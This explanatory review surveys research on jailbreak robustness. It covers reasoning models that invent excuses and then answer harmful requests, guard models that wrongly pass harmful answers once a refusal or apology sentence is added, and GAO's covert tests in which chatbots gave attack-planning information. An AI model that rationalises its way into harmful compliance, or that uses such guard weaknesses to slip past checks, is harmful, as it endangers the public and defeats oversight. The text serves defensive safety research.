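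Guan and colleagues reported that a model trained this way only on plain English requests also resisted jailbreaks in other languages and in text encodings. Other results on unfamiliar wording, such as o1's answers to past-tense requests, were weaker. Liu and colleagues compared their own method with several others, including STAR-1, which also teaches a model to reason from AI companies' usage policies. The STAR-1 model they tested was less safe without the usual chat format, so learning to reason about rules evidently did not stop it from depending on a surface feature. But that model was small and trained on about 1,000 safety examples, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's much larger models.

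### Models that talk themselves into answering

Reasoning can also weaken refusal. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that developers had trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. They sent the models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before the reasoning training and to between 60% and 95% after it.

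The written reasoning often contained an excuse that the model had made up. Asked how to get through a neighbour's locked door, for example, a model might suppose that the user is a locksmith or that the question is for a story. Attackers often add this kind of context to a request, but here the user had given none. One of the models, s1.1, had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. Yong and Bach found that none of these examples contained any of the most common phrases from the excuses, so the model probably did not copy the excuses from its training data.

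These excuses explain only some of the harmful answers. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to search the models' reasoning for excuses and found at least one behind roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The remaining answers must have another cause, such as a general increase in willingness to help. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5.

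The models often recognised the harm. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether each request was safe, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

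To see what an excuse does inside a model, Yong and Bach computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. They then measured how s1.1's internal states changed in 102 hand-labelled cases. On average, a sentence with an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. They also had the model rewrite each of these sentences, starting from the point just before the excuse, until it no longer contained one. The replacements hardly changed the compliance score (−0.2) or the harmfulness score (0.1). Steering the model towards perceived harmfulness after an excuse made it refuse more often.

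At first s1.1 identified the request as harmful, but its reasoning then seems to have lowered its assessment of the harm. This differs from a model that answers a request while still assessing it as harmful. However, the harmfulness direction may partly reflect which label the model is likely to give, as well as its assessment of harm. Yong and Bach derived the direction from answers in which the model labelled questions safe or unsafe, under instructions that told it which label to choose.

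Yong and Bach remedied this by retraining s1.1 from the same starting model with only 50 examples from STAR-1 added to the original 1,000. The new model refused over 95% of the harmful requests in two tests and did about as well as the original on science and mathematics.

However, about 37% of its safe responses still followed reasoning that contained an excuse. The new model had a lower compliance score, so the 50 examples may have made it more inclined to refuse without teaching it to stop inventing excuses. If so, it may also refuse more harmless requests. The two safety tests, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure this.

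A model has to consider innocent explanations to avoid over-refusal, and most people who ask about locks do have a good reason. It makes a mistake when it treats a possible explanation as if the user had given it, and then provides details that would be dangerous if that explanation were false. Yong and Bach cite earlier research which found that preventing such models from reasoning made them substantially safer. Whether reasoning helps therefore depends on how the model has learned to use it.

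### Judging the answer instead of the request

Reasoning about a request cannot recover a purpose that the request does not reveal, which was one possible reason why removing alarming phrases worked so well. The risk of answering depends on both the request and the answer:

$$\text{expected harm}=P(\text{harmful purpose}\mid x)\times \text{harm}(y).$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, and $\text{harm}(y)$ is the damage that someone with a harmful purpose could do with $y$. An attacker can make the first factor look very small by wording the request innocently. The second factor depends on what the answer contains, which a checker can read directly.

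Suppose someone asks how to get through a locked front door. The model has no way to check whether the person lives there. It could suggest calling a locksmith, who will ask for proof of address. That suggestion would help nearly everyone who is locked out but hardly any burglars. The model can infer that it is safer than instructions for defeating a particular lock without identifying the person.

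OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5 rewards answers on this basis by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. Detailed instructions might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, a bare refusal 1 and 0.1, and the advice about the locksmith 1 and 0.6. The rewards would then be 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model earns the highest reward by giving as much help as it safely can, whatever it suspects about the user. OpenAI found that models trained this way were more helpful than those given refusal training, were safer on requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, and gave less severe answers when they were unsafe.

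This training checks answers only while the model is learning. After training, the model's answer still depends on the request, so the wording can lead it to answer a harmful one. That may be why GPT-5 gave more unsafe answers to requests in verse than in prose.

Guard models check for harmful content while a language model is in use. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained guards on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One guard checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the guards reduced the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The guards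 were designed for a narrow set of dangers, mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so these results are weak evidence of how well guards would work against fraud or harassment.

Anthropic later found that a guard can miss harmful answers when it judges them in isolation. A disguised answer, such as a cake recipe whose ingredients stand for something else, can look harmless until one reads the request that explains the disguise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore describes a guard that checks each answer together with the conversation. A first check that uses little computing power, and includes probes of the model's internal states, passes only suspicious conversations to a larger guard. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Checking the conversation exposes the guard to the attacker's wording again, but the guard can compare that wording with the model's answer.

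### Guard models that treat a refusal as proof of safety

Guard models learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up shortcuts too. *When Refusal Looks Safe*, an August 2026 study, counted how two public training sets label answers to harmful requests. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 answers labelled as refusals were labelled unharmful. In GR-Train, all but 114 of 19,750 were. A guard that called every refusal in GR-Train harmless would match the labels for 99.4% of them without reading anything after the refusal.

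This imbalance probably comes from the way developers build such data. They often have safety-trained models write the harmless answers and models without safety training write the harmful ones. As a result, the data contain almost no answers that refuse and then help anyway.

But such answers do occur. In one of Yong and Bach's examples, the model called a request illegal and unethical, then gave step-by-step instructions. Llama 2 did something similar with the harmless question about killing time.

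The researchers tested nine guards by adding a one-sentence refusal to harmful answers. They tried three such sentences and counted a failure if any changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they tried three other sentences: an offer of information, a remark that the topic involves safety, and a fact about geography. The table shows results, in per cent, for 282 harmful answers with the extra sentence at the start.

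| Guard | Training data | Flagged when unchanged | Verdict flipped by a refusal | Verdict flipped by another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

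These percentages are shares of all the harmful answers, including those the guard had already missed. A refusal sentence flipped the verdict on 56% of the answers that WildGuard originally caught. The same sentence caused all of these failures, and with it WildGuard would catch only about 30% of the harmful answers, ignoring any verdicts that changed the other way.

The shortcut also appeared in guards whose training data are not public, and smaller versions were generally more vulnerable. Refusal sentences flipped 18.1% of verdicts for the smaller version of Llama Guard 3 and 6.4% for the larger one. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 8.9% for the smaller version and 6.0% for the larger one.

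A shortcut can depend on the meaning of a sentence as well as on its surface features. WildGuard seems to have detected that a sentence expressed a refusal, then wrongly taken this to mean that the rest of the answer was harmless. A fragment of a refusal sentence that did not express a refusal flipped none of its verdicts, a partial refusal flipped 4.6%, and the full sentence flipped 21.4%. Adding an apology to the full sentence raised this to 37.7%.

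Five of the guards also label each answer as a refusal or compliance. When a refusal sentence changed their verdict from harmful to harmless, this second label changed to "refusal" in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. In many cases, the guard still labeled the answer as compliance but no longer as harmful.

On a second test set, a refusal at the end of an answer flipped 59.4% of WildGuard's verdicts, slightly more than one at the start (54.8%). By contrast, Qi and colleagues found that in chat models, refusal training mainly affected the first few words of an answer. A guard reads the finished answer, so a refusal anywhere in it can influence the verdict.

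### Where the shortcut comes from and how to weaken it

The two guards trained on Aegis2 were barely more sensitive to refusals than to other sentences. *When Refusal Looks Safe* links this to 5,200 additional safe answers in Aegis2, many of which explain a danger or suggest an alternative instead of refusing. A guard can learn from these examples that safe answers need not be refusals, but the shortcut's error is to treat harmful answers as safe when they contain a refusal, and the examples don't correct that. The explanation may therefore be incomplete, particularly since the guards also differ in their starting models and training methods. Researchers could test it by training the same guard twice, once with harmful answers that contain refusals and once without.

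The researchers also reduced the guards' reliance on the shortcut without retraining them. They used 300 examples with a refusal at the start to find the attention heads and neurons in each guard that contributed to the error. They then switched these off, which removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of each guard's components. Across seven guards, the average share of flipped verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. It also fell for refusals in the middle or at the end of an answer, which the search had not used.

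The guards still detected genuine refusals about as well as before, so using a refusal as proof of safety seems partly separate from detecting one. But some of the improvement may have come from flagging more answers as harmful in general. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, flipped verdicts fell from 18.1% to 0.4%, but the published scores imply that the share of its harmful verdicts that were correct also fell, from about 70% to 56%. For WildGuard, flipped verdicts fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, while that share fell only from about 87% to 81%. The evidence that the method removed the shortcut is therefore much stronger for WildGuard.

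The shortcut also matters for measuring jailbreaks, because many researchers use guards as judge models. If a model apologises and then complies, a guard that classifies the answer as a refusal because of the apology will make the attack success rate look too low. Liu and colleagues used Llama Guard to measure safety. Their results may still be right, since the size of the error depends on how often the tested models mix refusals with harmful content. Researchers could check by removing refusal sentences from a sample of answers and judging them again.

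### How current systems do against persistent users

Jailbreaks have become harder to find but still exist. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. The time its experts needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Robustness also varies widely between models. In the multi-turn tests of October 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna resisted attacks far better than the older Llama-3.3 70B.

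*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. The tests covered whole products, including any filters around the model. GAO randomly assigned each product to one of two scenarios, a bomb attack or an attack on the electrical grid. All four products' safeguards activated, denying requests, removing information or suspending an account. Yet in less than 12 hours, each product also gave GAO information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

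GAO checked the information by consulting experts, doing its own research and visiting places the products had suggested. These checks were more demanding than those in most jailbreak studies, which usually rely on a judge model to decide whether an answer would be useful. GAO notes that the information was not new, but that the products turned it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

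The tests cannot provide success rates or a ranking of the products. ABC News reported in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) that GAO ran the experiment only once on each product and did not reveal which product gave which result. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards. No one appears to have repeated the tests on the newer versions.

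*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, describes the method in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts from a US standards agency, a research organisation and academic studies, but these failed on all four products. They then improvised follow-up messages based on each product's replies, and these worked. This fits the earlier evidence that developers fix known attacks while their models remain vulnerable to new ones, and that adaptive attacks do better than fixed prompts. However, a single run cannot separate the effect of adapting from that of trying more often.

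Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. That is less than 1%, yet GAO considered the information from every product sufficient for an attack. The three responses may have contained the crucial details, or many acceptable responses may have added up to a dangerous plan. In the second case, a guard that assessed each answer separately could judge every one correctly and still miss the danger. To catch it, the guard would have to assess everything the model had told the user so far.

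It is unclear whether these failures were due to wording or to false claims about the user's purpose. GAO says only that its investigators used "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", and withheld the details to prevent misuse. Brinsa's title suggests that the products were deceived. The investigators did use false identities, but posing as an ordinary user is different from inventing a legitimate reason for a dangerous request. GAO could help settle this without publishing any prompts by having independent reviewers count how many successful messages changed only the wording, how many claimed a false purpose and how many split the task into harmless-looking parts.
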